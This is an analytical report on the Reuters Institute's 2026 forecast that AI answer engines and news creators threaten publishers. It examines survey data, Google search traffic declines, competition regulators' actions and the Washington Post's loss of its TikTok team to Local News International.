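# Creators and generative AI as twin threats to news publishers in the Reuters Institute's 2026 predictions

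## What the Reuters Institute reported in January 2026

Many news publishers, whether newspapers, broadcasters or online-only outlets, rely on platforms run by other companies for part of their audience. These include Google, YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and, more recently, ChatGPT. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre in the University of Oxford's politics department, predicted that two changes would put more pressure on publishers. Generative AI, software that composes text, images or video on request, was giving people the substance of the news without their visiting a news site. Creators, individuals who publish in their own name on social and video platforms, were drawing attention away from newspapers and broadcasters.

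The prediction opens the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), an annual forecast for the news business by Nic Newman. He was a founding member of the BBC News website, advises news companies on digital strategy, and has been lead author of the Institute's yearly study of news audiences, the *Digital News Report*, since 2012. The forecast combines a survey of news executives, traffic data from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits to news sites, and Newman's own guesses about the year ahead. The headline figures come from the survey, so they reflect what executives expected to happen.

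### The survey and its funding

Between 18 November and 20 December 2025, 280 people in 51 countries and territories completed Newman's questionnaire. The Institute invited them because they held senior posts, such as editor-in-chief, chief executive or head of digital, and calls them a "strategic sample". Because the sample was not random, the results can't be generalised to all publishers with a calculated margin of error. A figure of 38% of respondents represents about a hundred senior people who agreed to answer.

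The previous edition gives some idea of who the respondents tend to be. For the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2025* (2025), Newman and Federica Cherubini surveyed 326 executives, most of them in the United States, Britain or elsewhere in Europe. Just over half worked for organisations with a print background, a quarter for broadcasters and about a fifth for outlets that began online. Many came from the richer, subscription-funded publishers of Northern Europe and the United States, which have more resources to fall back on than a local paper that depends on advertising.

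Several of Newman's results are net scores, the percentage of respondents answering "more" minus the percentage answering "less". YouTube's score of +74 for 2026 means that the share of executives planning to put more effort into YouTube was 74 percentage points higher than the share planning to put in less. The score does not measure how much more effort they planned.

Google helped to pay for the report through its Google News Initiative, which supports journalism. The Institute is named after its core funder, the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which has supported it since its launch in November 2006 and is the only funder with a role in its governance. But Google now gives more. The Google News Initiative was the only funder that the Institute listed as giving more than £1 million in the 2024–25 academic year. YouTube, which Google owns, gave between £200,000 and £500,000, the same bracket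 as the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Together, Google and YouTube provided 30% or more of the Institute's turnover of about £3.9 million. Google also runs the search engine that publishers fear and the video service on which many creators work. Newman's findings are hardly flattering to Google, but that doesn't settle whether its money influences which questions the Institute asks.

### Two forces

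The argument about AI starts with search. Search engines used to answer a query with a list of links, and a publisher gained a visit when someone clicked on its link. Publishers call visits that come through links on other services "referral traffic". Answer engines reply with a written answer instead of a list of links. Google's search page now includes AI Overviews, which are summaries above some results, and AI Mode, a separate tab that answers in conversation. Newman cites a figure that AI Overviews appear on about 10% of search results in the United States. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity offer similar answers as standalone services.

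All of these can draw on publishers' own reporting. If the answer satisfies the reader, the search may end without a visit to any website, which is known as a zero-click search. People in the industry use "Google Zero" to mean the point at which Google sends publishers almost no visits. Google also sends readers to publishers through Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles and videos that appears on phones without a search. Falls in search and Discover traffic are therefore separate events, even though both appear in a publisher's accounts as fewer visits from Google.

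News creators, also called influencers, are individuals or small groups who publish on news or public affairs mainly through social and video platforms. They include Hugo Travers, who explains the news to under-30s in France as HugoDécrypte, and Johnny Harris, a former video producer at the American publisher Vox who now makes explainers for millions of YouTube subscribers. Newman thinks creators are gaining at the expense of institutions that can feel "less relevant, less interesting, and less authentic". In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), he called this "the other big, mega trend" and said it is happening because creators build a direct connection with their audience, and people now give more of their limited time to individuals than to brands.

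Newman does not expect AI to eliminate publishers' traffic, and he acknowledges that most creators do not compete directly with news media. They may still compete with it for people's free time. He says the pace of change varies a good deal between countries and age groups. He also gives a lot of room to politicians as a further source of trouble for the industry, because they sue news organisations, brand them "fake news", or avoid them by talking to friendly podcasters.

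Newman wrote of "two powerful forces". Search Engine Journal's *Survey*, an article for people who work in search marketing, called them "two potential threats". The change is small and defensible, since Newman himself writes that AI "threatens to upend the news industry". But "threats", unlike "forces", leaves no room for Newman's expectation that publishers will use AI in their own newsrooms and borrow the style, and sometimes the services, of creators.

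### The forecast of a 43% fall in search traffic

The report's most widely repeated figure is a forecast that publishers' traffic from search engines will fall by 43% in three years. Newman asked executives how they thought this traffic might change over that period, and they answered on a slider from +100% (double the traffic) to –100% (no traffic). The forecast is the average answer from the 268 of 280 respondents who answered the question.

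Expectations varied widely around that average. A few optimists expected to lose less than 20% of their search traffic, and about a fifth of respondents expected to lose more than 75%. If exactly one in five expected a loss of between 75% and 100%, that group would account for 15 to 20 points of the 43% average, and the rest would have expected to lose only about 29% to 35% on average. Most of the executives may therefore have expected losses well below 43%, while a minority expected something close to Google Zero.

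The figure is an average in which a national newspaper with tens of millions of visits and a regional site with a few thousand each count as one answer, so it does not estimate how many visits the industry as a whole will lose. The question, as Newman prints it, also did not mention AI. An executive who expected Google to change its ranking rules, or younger readers to stop searching for news, would have moved the slider the same way.

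The executives' forecast of a 43% fall over three years works out at about 17% a year. That is about half the rate Chartbeat recorded in the year to November 2025, when Google search traffic to news sites fell by a third. Three more years of losing a third would remove about 70% of the remaining traffic. Either the executives thought the worst was over, or many had not seen such a steep fall on their own sites.

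### Confidence in journalism and in one's own business

Only 38% of the respondents said they were confident about the prospects for journalism in the year ahead, while 53% were confident about those of their own business. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2022* (2022), published before ChatGPT existed, reported the same 15-point gap, so the gap in 2026 is not necessarily a sign that executives are complacent about the current threats to their own businesses.

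| Edition | Confident about journalism | Confident about own business | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 2025 | 41% | 56% | 15 points |
| 2026 | 38% | 53% | 15 points |

Confidence in journalism and business confidence are both 22 points lower than in 2022. The fall in confidence in journalism is hard to attribute to lost search traffic, because 19 of the 22 points had already gone by the 2025 edition. The executives answered that survey in late 2024, when Chartbeat's figures still showed Google search traffic to news sites holding steady. Fear of a decline may have contributed, since 74% of respondents that year said they were worried about one. But the reasons they gave for low confidence in journalism were mainly political: polarisation, attacks on the press, and the capture of news organisations by governments or their allies. The 2026 edition added the loss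 of American aid money for independent media abroad and the fall in traffic itself. All these comparisons call for some caution, because the Institute invites a fresh set of people each year and the mix changes. Business confidence also has not fallen steadily, since the 56% in 2025 was a marked recovery from the year before.

Another survey found more optimism. For *World Press Trends Outlook 2025-2026*, Radcliffe, Nel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 172 news executives in the summer of 2025 on behalf of WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. About half of the respondents worked in developing economies, and 62.9% of the executives were optimistic about their business over the next 12 months. The ten-point difference between this survey and Newman's is weak evidence, because "optimistic" does not mean quite the same as "confident" and the surveys were some months apart. It does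 count a little against the suspicion that Newman's sample, with its well-off subscription publishers, makes the industry seem more confident than it is.

Newman asked different questions about creators in the 2025 and 2026 editions, so the figures cannot show how many executives changed their minds. In 2025 he asked whether the rise of influencers and creators was good or bad for journalism, and opinion was split almost evenly, with 28% positive and 27% negative. In 2026 he asked about competition with the respondents' own product, and 70% were concerned that creators were taking time and attention away from publishers' content. Someone could reasonably think creators are good for journalism and still worry about competing with them.

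### How publishers turn attention into money

Whether any of this threatens a publisher's survival depends on how it makes money. Advertising ties income to visits most directly, because much of the revenue from ads around articles and videos rises and falls with the number of pages people open. At Reach, which owns the *Daily Mirror* and many British local papers, views of the company's own pages fell 40% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, largely because Google was sending fewer readers, according to InPublishing. The part of Reach's digital revenue that depends on volume fell 16.2%, and its total digital revenue fell from £61.1 million to £54.2 million.

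Losing search traffic hurts subscription revenue more slowly. People usually follow a link, return a few times and perhaps sign up for a newsletter before they pay, a process publishers call the subscription funnel. Search has been one way into it. A publisher that loses search visitors keeps its existing subscribers, at least for a while, but later gains fewer new ones. The New York Times Company had about 13.35 million subscribers in the middle of 2026, according to PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains 20.7% to $114 million* (2026). It added 280,000 digital subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, down from 460,000 in the third quarter of 2025. A company with that many subscribers can wait out a bad year for traffic, which Reach cannot do.

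Public broadcasters such as the BBC are funded mainly by a licence fee or a grant, so a lost visit doesn't immediately reduce their income. But a broadcaster that reaches fewer people has a weaker political case for making everyone pay. When Newman wrote, Swiss voters were about to decide on a proposal to cut the annual licence fee by more than a third, and populist parties in Britain, Germany and Sweden were calling for less public funding or a narrower remit.

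Most commercial publishers have several sources of income. In the WAN-IFRA survey, print brought in 43.6% of revenue and digital advertising and subscriptions 31%. The remaining 25.4% came from other sources such as events, business services and partnerships, a share that had nearly doubled since 2021. (A broader estimate in the same publication, which uses data from the consultancy PwC, puts print at 65%.) AI companies may also pay to license publishers' content, though only a fifth of Newman's respondents expected substantial money from such deals. For many newspapers, a collapse in search traffic would first hurt digital revenue, which is smaller than print revenue but which they were counting on to replace it.

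AI answers and creators threaten this income in different ways. When someone looking for information gets an AI answer instead of visiting a publisher's site, the publisher loses an advertising sale and a possible future subscriber. A creator may hold people's attention so well that they never search, and can then earn advertising and subscription income from the same audience.

Newman discusses both creators and generative AI without saying which will do more damage, and opinions differ. Some hold that AI answers are the greater threat because they cut off the visits that fund reporting. Others say creators are, because they compete for the audience's loyalty as well as its clicks. More sceptical observers think both continue a drift away from news sites that began before chatbots could answer questions about the news.

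## The view that AI answers are the greater threat

The publishers most alarmed by AI argue that answer engines use publishers' own material to take visits away from news sites. Three organisations have made this case at length. DMG Media owns the *Daily Mail*, *Metro* and *New Scientist*. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP) represents digital publishers in Britain. Digital Content Next is an American trade body whose members range from national newsrooms to entertainment brands.

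In *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, a 2025 submission to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), DMG Media recalled warning in 2023 that AI "could destroy the economic foundation of journalism altogether", and said it believed this was now happening. The AOP and three associations of smaller publishers, writing to the CMA as the Independent Media Alliance (2025), expected the British news market to collapse "not over years, but within months" if the CMA did nothing. The market had not collapsed by June 2026, when the CMA ordered Google to give publishers more control over their content. In *Facts*, Kint (2025), the chief executive of Digital Content Next, made a narrower point that holds up better. Earlier Google features quoted a little of a publisher's page, whereas AI answers "don't just excerpt; they replace".

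All three were lobbying. DMG Media wants Google to pay for content and is suing it in the United States over advertising technology. They were also writing about Google, so they had no reason to weigh AI against creators. The case for AI as the greater threat rests mainly on publishers' dependence on Google. A publisher that loses viewers to a YouTuber can hire the YouTuber or copy the format, but it can't do either with Google. Google has over 90% of the British search market and sends publishers more visitors than all other outside services combined, according to Impress' *Response to the Competition and Market Authority’s (CMA) Consultation*, a 2026 submission that the AOP co-signed. Google can also change its search results very quickly. In April 2025 the share of DMG Media's tracked American search terms that produced an AI Overview rose overnight from about 7.5% to more than 15%.

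### How an answer engine uses a publisher's work

When someone asks a question, the system first looks for pages that might answer it. Google can use the web index it built for ordinary search. It may also split a long question into shorter ones. In an interview quoted in *Google Search boss* (2025), Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, explained that few pages cover every part of a long question well, so the system looks for pages on each part.

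A language model then writes a single reply using what the system has retrieved. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Unlike training, which permanently changes the model, grounding affects only the individual reply, as DMG Media explains in its second submission, *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*. For news, grounding matters more than training because a model cannot have learned in training what happened at a hearing this morning. It needs someone's account of the hearing when a user asks.

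An AI answer links to some of the pages it draws on, but many readers don't get far enough to see all the links. DMG Media cites a usability study in which 70% of people never read past the first third of an AI Overview.

### Where the reader stops

Even when an AI Overview doesn't satisfy the reader, it can push the publisher's link so far down the page that fewer people notice it. DMG Media said its own click rate had fallen by as much as 89%.

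AI Mode gives a longer answer with no ordinary list of results underneath. On a phone, a source may shrink to a link symbol without the publisher's name or a line from the story. DMG Media was especially worried about people who already read the *Daily Mail*. Many of them type its name into Google as a shortcut and then spend half an hour or more on the site. The ordinary results page gave them a menu of the day's stories, but AI Mode gave them a summary of the newspaper's history and structure, apparently taken largely from Wikipedia. Google could easily change this, but in 2025 AI Mode could divert a newspaper's regular readers as well as strangers who had searched for a fact.

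Chatbots such as ChatGPT put their sources behind a small citations button and encourage people to keep talking. Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of British adults for the AOP, and the AOP's Richard Reeves reports the results in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026). Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click on at least one media link in a reply, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. Twice as many ChatGPT users as AI Mode users said their next step would be a follow-up question inside the service.

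These results rest on what people said they would do, and the one for AI Mode looks too optimistic about clicks. DMG Media cites American data in which only 4.5% of AI Mode sessions led to a click. The comparison between light and heavy users may be more informative. About a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves concludes that habit makes people stop clicking, but it is equally possible that people who never liked clicking use AI Mode more often.

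Ipsos also found that about a third of users saw no need to click through to a source if they completely trusted it, and the same proportion saw no need if they completely distrusted it. A respected newspaper's name may therefore reassure people that the summary is good enough.

AI browsers, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, can summarise an article that someone has opened. Some can also visit several sites on a person's behalf and return a digest of the news. The software then loads the publisher's page, but nobody sees the page or its advertisements. In January the Reuters Institute asked whether such a summary should count as a human visit, which matters to anyone who sells advertising by the visit.

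Automatic briefings also reach users without a search, so there is no results page where a publisher could compete for a click. Huxe, an app built by former Google engineers, makes an audio briefing from a user's email, interests and the day's top news. OpenAI's Pulse prepares cards based on what the user has previously asked ChatGPT.

Both kinds of product were new when Newman surveyed executives, but 75% of respondents expected these changes to have a large or very large impact on publishers over the next three years. The Reuters Institute figure covers browsers, briefings and other tools that act for the user, so it doesn't identify which of them worried respondents most. A large impact isn't necessarily a bad one, although few of the consequences Newman describes would help publishers sell advertising.

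### A television listing and a witness's evidence

Suppose someone asks what time a drama is on television tonight. An AI system retrieves some listings pages and replies that it starts at nine on BBC One. The listings site loses the visit because the person has nothing else to find out, and it has little bargaining power because many other sites carry the same schedule.

Now suppose someone asks what a former minister told a public inquiry that afternoon. The system retrieves several news reports, and the model generates the answer that the minister denied having seen a written warning. That is enough for a mildly curious reader, but one who wants to judge the denial needs the minister's exact words, the question that prompted them, the email that the inquiry's lawyer then produced and what an earlier witness said about it. A summary with all of this would be about as long as a news article.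 Some readers will therefore click through to the reports, though perhaps fewer than when the results page showed only headlines.

The threat to a page depends on how much of its value fits into a sentence or two. Service journalism, meaning practical information such as listings, recipes and how-to guides, often fits quite well. Executives seem to agree. In the Reuters Institute survey, service journalism had a net score of –42 for planned effort. "Evergreen" content, which stays useful for months and includes travel guides and product reviews, scored –32.

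The AOP's traffic figures mostly fit this account. In *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, Reeves (2026) reports that a consultancy compared visits from Google to eight British publishing groups in the first and second quarters of 2025.

| Type of content or publisher | Change in visits from Google |
|---|---|
| Guides and how-to articles | down more than 20% |
| Reportage | down 4% |
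| Product reviews | down 1% |
| Interviews | up 1% |
| Opinion and commentary | up 4% |
| News publishers | down about 5% |
| Consumer and business-to-business publishers | down 18% |

Digital Content Next found a similar split among its members in May and June 2025. The median fall in visits from Google search was 7% for news brands and 14% for other members, according to Kint.

Some of the AOP's other results fit the theory poorly. Visits to travel content rose 22% and visits to health and wellness content rose 7%, although both are full of questions that an AI can answer. Visits to product reviews hardly changed. The AOP compared a winter quarter with a spring quarter, so the seasons probably explain part of this and may also exaggerate some of the falls. Visits to how-to articles on finance and business fell 52%, but Britain's main deadline for personal tax returns is at the end of January,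 and people presumably look for help before it. The figures are decent evidence that guides are more exposed than reporting, but they don't show that all lifestyle content is in trouble.

A smaller loss of readers does not make the inquiry report safe either. Digital Content Next's members get 78% of their digital revenue from advertising, and Kint argues that each point of lost search traffic squeezes the budgets that pay for investigations. If listings and recipes help pay for the reporter at the inquiry, losing that revenue could end the coverage even if AI never summarised it.

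### Whether hard news is still exempt

In January 2026 the Reuters Institute described searches about hard news as "largely exempted" from AI Overviews. The exemption dates from May 2024, when, as Digiday has noted, Reid wrote that Google aimed not to show overviews for hard news, "where freshness and factuality are important". Google did not promise to keep overviews out of hard news searches altogether, and it decides which searches are about news.

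According to DMG Media, Google's test is whether the results include Top Stories, a row of recent articles. This makes the protection short-lived. In 2025 DMG Media found that AI Overviews replaced Top Stories once a story stopped trending, typically after six to nine hours. A search about the minister's evidence might therefore show news reports on the afternoon of the hearing and an AI summary the next morning. Overviews also appeared above Top Stories, especially for entertainment news.

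Nobody seems to have published a count from late 2026 of how often overviews appear on hard-news searches, but some indirect evidence suggests that the exemption still applies. An executive at the *Daily Mail* told Digiday that overviews had not become significantly more common for the search terms the newspaper targets, though Google could turn them on for more searches whenever it liked. In July 2026 Reeves still thought that tighter limits on news probably explained news publishers' smaller losses, but that view was based on year-old traffic data.

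Other evidence suggests that the exemption has weakened. *AI's got news for you* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, tested four AI tools, including AI Overviews, on news queries. Overviews must therefore appear for some news queries, although the test measured which outlets AI tools cite, not how often overviews appear. Interface's policy brief *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026) puts overviews on more than 60% of American Google searches, far above the 10% that Newman cited. Such estimates depend heavily on which searches are sampled. In the summer of 2025, DMG Media found a rate of 21% for its own American search terms while citing someone else's estimate of 50%.

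Most likely, Google still holds overviews back from many breaking stories in December 2026, but the protection is patchy and fades within a day. It also applies only to overviews. AI Mode gives an AI answer to every query, and other companies' chatbots don't have to follow Google's rule. The AOP and its allies complained in Impress' submission that clicking on an overview now took people into Google's Gemini service, where the links came at the bottom. "Largely exempt" therefore describes only overviews in the first hours of a story, and understates the threat to news publishers.

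### Supplying the product that replaces the visit

Publishers also object that they had no real choice about supplying the material. A website can turn away a crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, by naming it in a file called robots.txt. But Google used one crawler for both search and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocked it would also have disappeared from the ordinary results. Google offered a separate control, Google-Extended, which kept pages out of the Gemini app and the training of future Gemini models. According to DMG Media, it did not let publishers withhold their work from the AI answers in search.

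The News Media Association, whose members publish about 900 British titles, made the same complaint to the CMA. In its 2026 submission, DMG Media accused Google of using its power in search to "force publishers to provide access to valuable content for free". Google traditionally defended this by saying it sent publishers visitors in return, but when a summary replaces the visit, Google still uses the reporting without sending a visitor.

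Publishers can now, at least in principle, keep their content out of Google's AI answers. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliged Google to give them effective controls, and Google has introduced an opt-out from AI Overviews and AI Mode. But in November some publishers, including the *Daily Mail*, were waiting for Google's click data before testing the opt-out (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

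Publishers have good reason to hesitate before withdrawing their work. If one newspaper withdraws its report of the minister's evidence, Google can summarise a rival's. The reader still gets an answer, and the newspaper that withdrew loses even its small link. Publishers might do better if they all withdrew, but each has an incentive to stay in while the others do. Even an exclusive story may give its publisher less leverage than it should, because Google sometimes ranks a rival's rewritten version above the original, according to Impress and its co-signatories.

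### Google's reply

Reid gave Google's main answer in August 2025, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She wrote that people were happier with search and using it more than ever, and that total clicks from ordinary results to websites were "relatively stable year-over-year". She also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which people do not quickly go back. She attributed reports of dramatic declines to flawed methods, isolated examples and falls that predated the AI features. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* pointed out that she did not explain what "relatively stable" meant.

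Google has kept to this position. In 2026 Reid said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page for a quick fact and leaves (Search Engine Land, *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). In November she said that people want "AI and the web", though she accepted that AI can easily replace some websites (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). Another senior executive, Nick Fox, told the BBC that "the web is thriving" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

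Reid's claim about the total could be true even if news publishers are losing heavily, because the total covers every kind of website. Forums, shops and video services may have gained what newspapers lost. DMG Media found in 2025 that Google's own YouTube was by far the most visible source in AI Overviews in Britain and the United States.

The point about bounce clicks is fair for readers, who save a few seconds, but less comforting for publishers that depend on advertising. Someone who looks up when a television show starts and leaves after ten seconds has still seen an advertisement, and the publisher may have earned almost as much from that visit as from a longer one. A publisher that depends on subscriptions has less to lose, because such a visitor was unlikely to subscribe.

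DMG Media also disputes that the remaining clicks are better. Using data from March to July 2025, it compared its top 100 article pages that appeared with an AI Overview with its top 100 that appeared without one. Visitors to the first group spent less time on the site and were more likely to leave immediately. This does not show that the overviews made the visits worse, because the two groups contained different articles, and overviews may appear more often for questions that people want answered quickly.

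On 1 December 2026 Google began to show website owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. Google said that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features had a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026) found that most of the sites checked in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* did not have a higher rate, but acknowledged that they were not a fair sample. The new reports count only the clicks that people made, so they cannot show how many visits a publisher would have had without the AI summaries.

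## The view that creators are the greater threat

The argument that creators do more damage to publishers than AI starts with how people spend their time when they aren't looking anything up. They open YouTube or TikTok, watch whoever appears, and may hear about the day's events without coming across a newspaper's site. Changes to Google's results page don't affect them then because they aren't searching.

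In the Reuters Institute's survey, 70% of executives were concerned about creators taking time and attention, and 39% were concerned about losing talent to the creator business. These answers don't rank creators above AI, because the questions were about creators alone. But AI doesn't cause publishers to lose talent in the same way, since a columnist whose work is summarised by a chatbot still works for the newspaper.

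### How a feed chooses a video

Early social networks mostly showed people posts from accounts they followed, so a newspaper with a large following could count on reaching some of it. TikTok's main feed also draws on accounts the viewer has never heard of, and YouTube and Instagram now do much the same with short videos. Software ranks the videos by its estimate of how likely the viewer is to keep watching, comment or share, based on what they and similar people have watched before. If the first people to see a new video watch it to the end, the platform shows it to more people.

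A well-known name helps in such a feed only if it keeps people watching. A student with a phone competes with a national broadcaster for the same slot, and often wins it. In its 2025 mapping of news creators in 24 countries, the Reuters Institute found that news organisations had particular trouble attracting attention on TikTok and Instagram.

A publisher that does well in the feed still gets few visits from it. An AI Overview includes some links, but someone watching a short video usually has to look for a link to the full article and can easily swipe to the next video instead.

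In the earlier example of the former minister's evidence to the inquiry, a newspaper pays a reporter to sit through the hearing. That evening, one creator can read the reports and film a one-minute explanation, and another can spend an hour arguing about whether the minister was lying. Neither has to pay anyone to attend. Their viewers learn roughly what they would have learned from an AI answer, but from someone whose face and jokes they know and whom they may want to watch again the next day.

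Audiences' attachment to individual creators is the main reason to think creators could do lasting damage to publishers. A publisher can copy a creator's format but not the person, and a creator it hires can leave.

### How creators make money

Platforms sell advertising around videos and share the income with creators. Payment generally rises with views, but the platform sets the terms. In January 2026, as TikTok's American business passed to new owners, Dylan Page, who posts as News Daddy, complained that his revenue per thousand views had fallen to "the lowest amount possible" (Brooker, 2026, *How Dave Jorgenson took the Washington Post video audience with him*). Page also said TikTok had removed five of his videos in two days, and announced that he would leave the app briefly in protest.

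Sponsorship gives creators income that depends less on the platform. Companies pay creators to mention their products or to attach the company's name to a show, and politicians pay creators too. On the Media's *Dave Jorgenson on Politics in the Influencer Age*, an American public radio interview from September 2026, followed a segment on what the programme called a "plague" of influencers making endorsement videos for money. Newspapers also sell political advertising, but their reporters don't usually present it.

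Creators compete with publishers most directly when they ask viewers to pay. A membership or a paid newsletter comes out of the same household budget as a newspaper subscription, and creators can make the request personal. Local News International, a small video company, asks people on its membership page, *Upgrade*, to keep "my independent journalism free from corporate overlords". In late 2026 it was offering 25% off an annual membership.

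Few creators earn much, according to the Reuters Institute, and many burn out from the pressure to keep posting. Those who last tend to take on some of a publisher's costs. Hugo Travers of HugoDécrypte, for example, now employs more than 20 people. So newsrooms are probably competing with teams rather than individuals, at least among the creators with the largest audiences.

### What the 2025 mapping found

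In their 2025 survey, the Institute's researchers asked people who got news from social or video networks about one of those networks, chosen at random. Respondents picked the kinds of source they paid most attention to there, such as mainstream outlets or creators who focus on news, and typed in up to three names for each. A similar question from 2024 added more names in 18 of the 24 countries. The researchers sorted out misspellings and abbreviations with text-matching software and ChatGPT, checked the results by hand, and asked experts on each country to review them. The final list had about 40,000 individuals.

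This method picks up people a journalism school wouldn't think to include, but it can't show what share of the population follows any of them. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, it also reflects the habits of younger English speakers rather than the whole population.

The researchers sorted the creators who cover the traditional news agenda into four types.

| Type | What they do | Example | Competition with publishers |
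|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | Discuss politics, often on long chat shows | Tucker Carlson, United States | Strong for outlets that depend on political coverage |
| News and investigation | Break stories or spend months on them | Michael West, Australia | Weak, because the work earns little money |
| Explanation | Retell the news in simple terms | HugoDécrypte, France | Takes younger viewers but relies on publishers' reporting |
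| Specialism | Cover one subject in depth | Fabrizio Romano, football transfers | Strong, and often comes from publishers' former staff |

The Reuters Institute puts comedians, celebrity interviewers, gamers, musicians and lifestyle influencers in a separate "news-adjacent" group. They discuss public affairs only some of the time, but many have larger audiences than the news creators. The Institute links them to the shrinking audience for American late-night television, such as *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*.

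Respondents mentioned commentary more than any other type. The Institute gives no percentage, and a count of names couldn't measure how much of the content is opinion. Joe Rogan counts as a commentator, though he is also a comedian, and some explainers also offer commentary. "Mostly opinion" seems to fit the best-known political names, but the mapping can't establish whether it also fits the thousands of creators whom only a few people mentioned.

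The prominence of commentary matters because commentary is cheap to make and, online, free of the impartiality rules that apply to broadcasters in some countries. Visits from Google to opinion pieces also held up well in the AOP's figures. If that pattern holds, creators are strongest in a kind of journalism that AI has so far harmed relatively little.

The threat from creators varies more by country than the threat from Google. In the United States, Brazil, Thailand and Kenya, creators get a lot of attention, and social media users mostly say they pay more attention to creators than to news brands. In Northern Europe and Japan, news brands usually get more attention than creators. Even the top creators in smaller countries struggle to reach a million subscribers on any one platform, and their videos typically get tens of thousands of views. Attention also varies by age. Among social media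 users under 35, 48% paid attention to creators for news and 41% to mainstream media, while older users paid more attention to mainstream media.

### Dave Jorgenson and the Washington Post

If viewers follow a person rather than an institution, a publisher will probably lose much of its audience when that person leaves, as the *Washington Post* did in 2025.

Dave Jorgenson, a video producer at The Washington Post, started its TikTok account in May 2019, when many people still thought the app was for teenagers dancing. He made short comic sketches about the news. In six years the account drew nearly 2 million followers and more than a billion views, according to Depth Perception's *From The Washington Post’s TikTok to his own media empire*. Page's *Dave Jorgenson Bio* (2026), written for a conference, lists another 680,000 followers for the short videos that the Post put on YouTube as Washington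 Post Universe.

In February 2025 Jorgenson launched a weekly series called *Local News International* on his personal channel, with the Post as producer. Nieman Lab's *The Washington Post’s TikTok guy will publish a Post-produced news series* (2025) noted at the time that most publishers avoid such arrangements for fear that the journalist will leave and take the audience along. Five months later Jorgenson left and turned the series into a company of the same name (LNI). Micah Gelman, the Post's director of video, and Lauren Saks, Jorgenson's editor, left with him. In an interview carried by KDLL (2025), an Alaskan public radio station, Jorgenson said that Saks had approved more than 4,000 of the TikToks and that the three were taking a "built-in infrastructure" from the Post.

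Views of the Washington Post Universe channel on YouTube fell 85%, from 54 million in April 2025 to 8.2 million in September, according to research by Matt Karolian that Brooker cites. This drop overstates the effect of Jorgenson's departure because it is measured from the channel's peak, three months before he left, and some of the fall may have happened while he was still there.

Brooker's own publication, Press Gazette, then compared the channels for January 2026.

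| Channel | Videos | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| LNI on YouTube | 14 | 22.4 million |
| Washington Post main channel on YouTube | 139 | 20.7 million |
| Washington Post Universe on YouTube | 9 | 3.2 million |
| LNI on TikTok | 13 | 2.2 million |
| Washington Post Universe on TikTok | 8 | 1.9 million |

On YouTube, three people who had left the Post six months earlier got more views from 14 videos than its main channel got from 139. That is strong evidence that many viewers cared more about Jorgenson than about the newspaper. But LNI and the Washington Post Universe together had 25.6 million views, less than half of what the Universe channel alone had the previous April. Even if every LNI viewer had come from the Post, that would leave a lot of the lost viewing unexplained. TikTok gives less support to the idea that viewers preferred Jorgenson. The Post's videos there averaged 242,000 views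 each and LNI's averaged 169,000, so the Post was still doing respectably without him.

The comparison is less informative about Jorgenson after January, because the Post cut its video operation. It laid off about a third of its newsroom in early 2026. *Nobody Asked for This Washington Post Podcast*, a hostile opinion piece in The New Republic, reported that by May the video team had shrunk from about 60 people to three in two years, and that the TikTok account had stopped posting original videos and was resharing footage from news agencies. Meanwhile, LNI's YouTube subscribers rose from 258,000 in February to more than 425,000 in August, and its TikTok followers from 220,000 to nearly 350,000.

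CJR's *Defusing Misinformation Through Humor* (2026) reported that LNI was also profitable by August. The videos may not pay for themselves, since Saks and Gelman also advise other newsrooms on video for a fee, and the company has a grant from MediaWise, with which it is setting up a network of teenage creators.

Jorgenson blames the Post's managers for the split and says video was not getting the support it needed. The paper's executive editor, Matt Murray, came close to agreeing when he wrote in a memo about the layoffs that areas such as video had not kept up with changes in how people get news. The case is therefore partly about a publisher that neglected a successful product. The financial damage is also unclear, since views on TikTok and YouTube are worth much less to a newspaper than subscriptions. The New Republic cites figures showing that the Post lost about 250,000 subscribers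 after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris in October 2024, a loss that was not caused by staff leaving for TikTok.

### Why journalists leave

Jorgenson's departure was part of what the Reuters Institute calls a "talent exodus". The economist Paul Krugman gave up a *New York Times* column and now writes on Substack, where writers sell newsletters directly to readers. Taylor Lorenz left the Post to write about internet culture on Substack and host a podcast. A specialist with a loyal following can now work without the costs of a newspaper and keep more of the revenue.

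Journalists also leave for reasons other than money. Jorgenson told CJR that the Post promoted people who did well to management because that was how it could pay them more. Jorgenson wanted the raise but also wanted to keep making videos. A newspaper could fix that fairly easily, but it would find it harder to satisfy a commentator who leaves to escape editing or impartiality rules.

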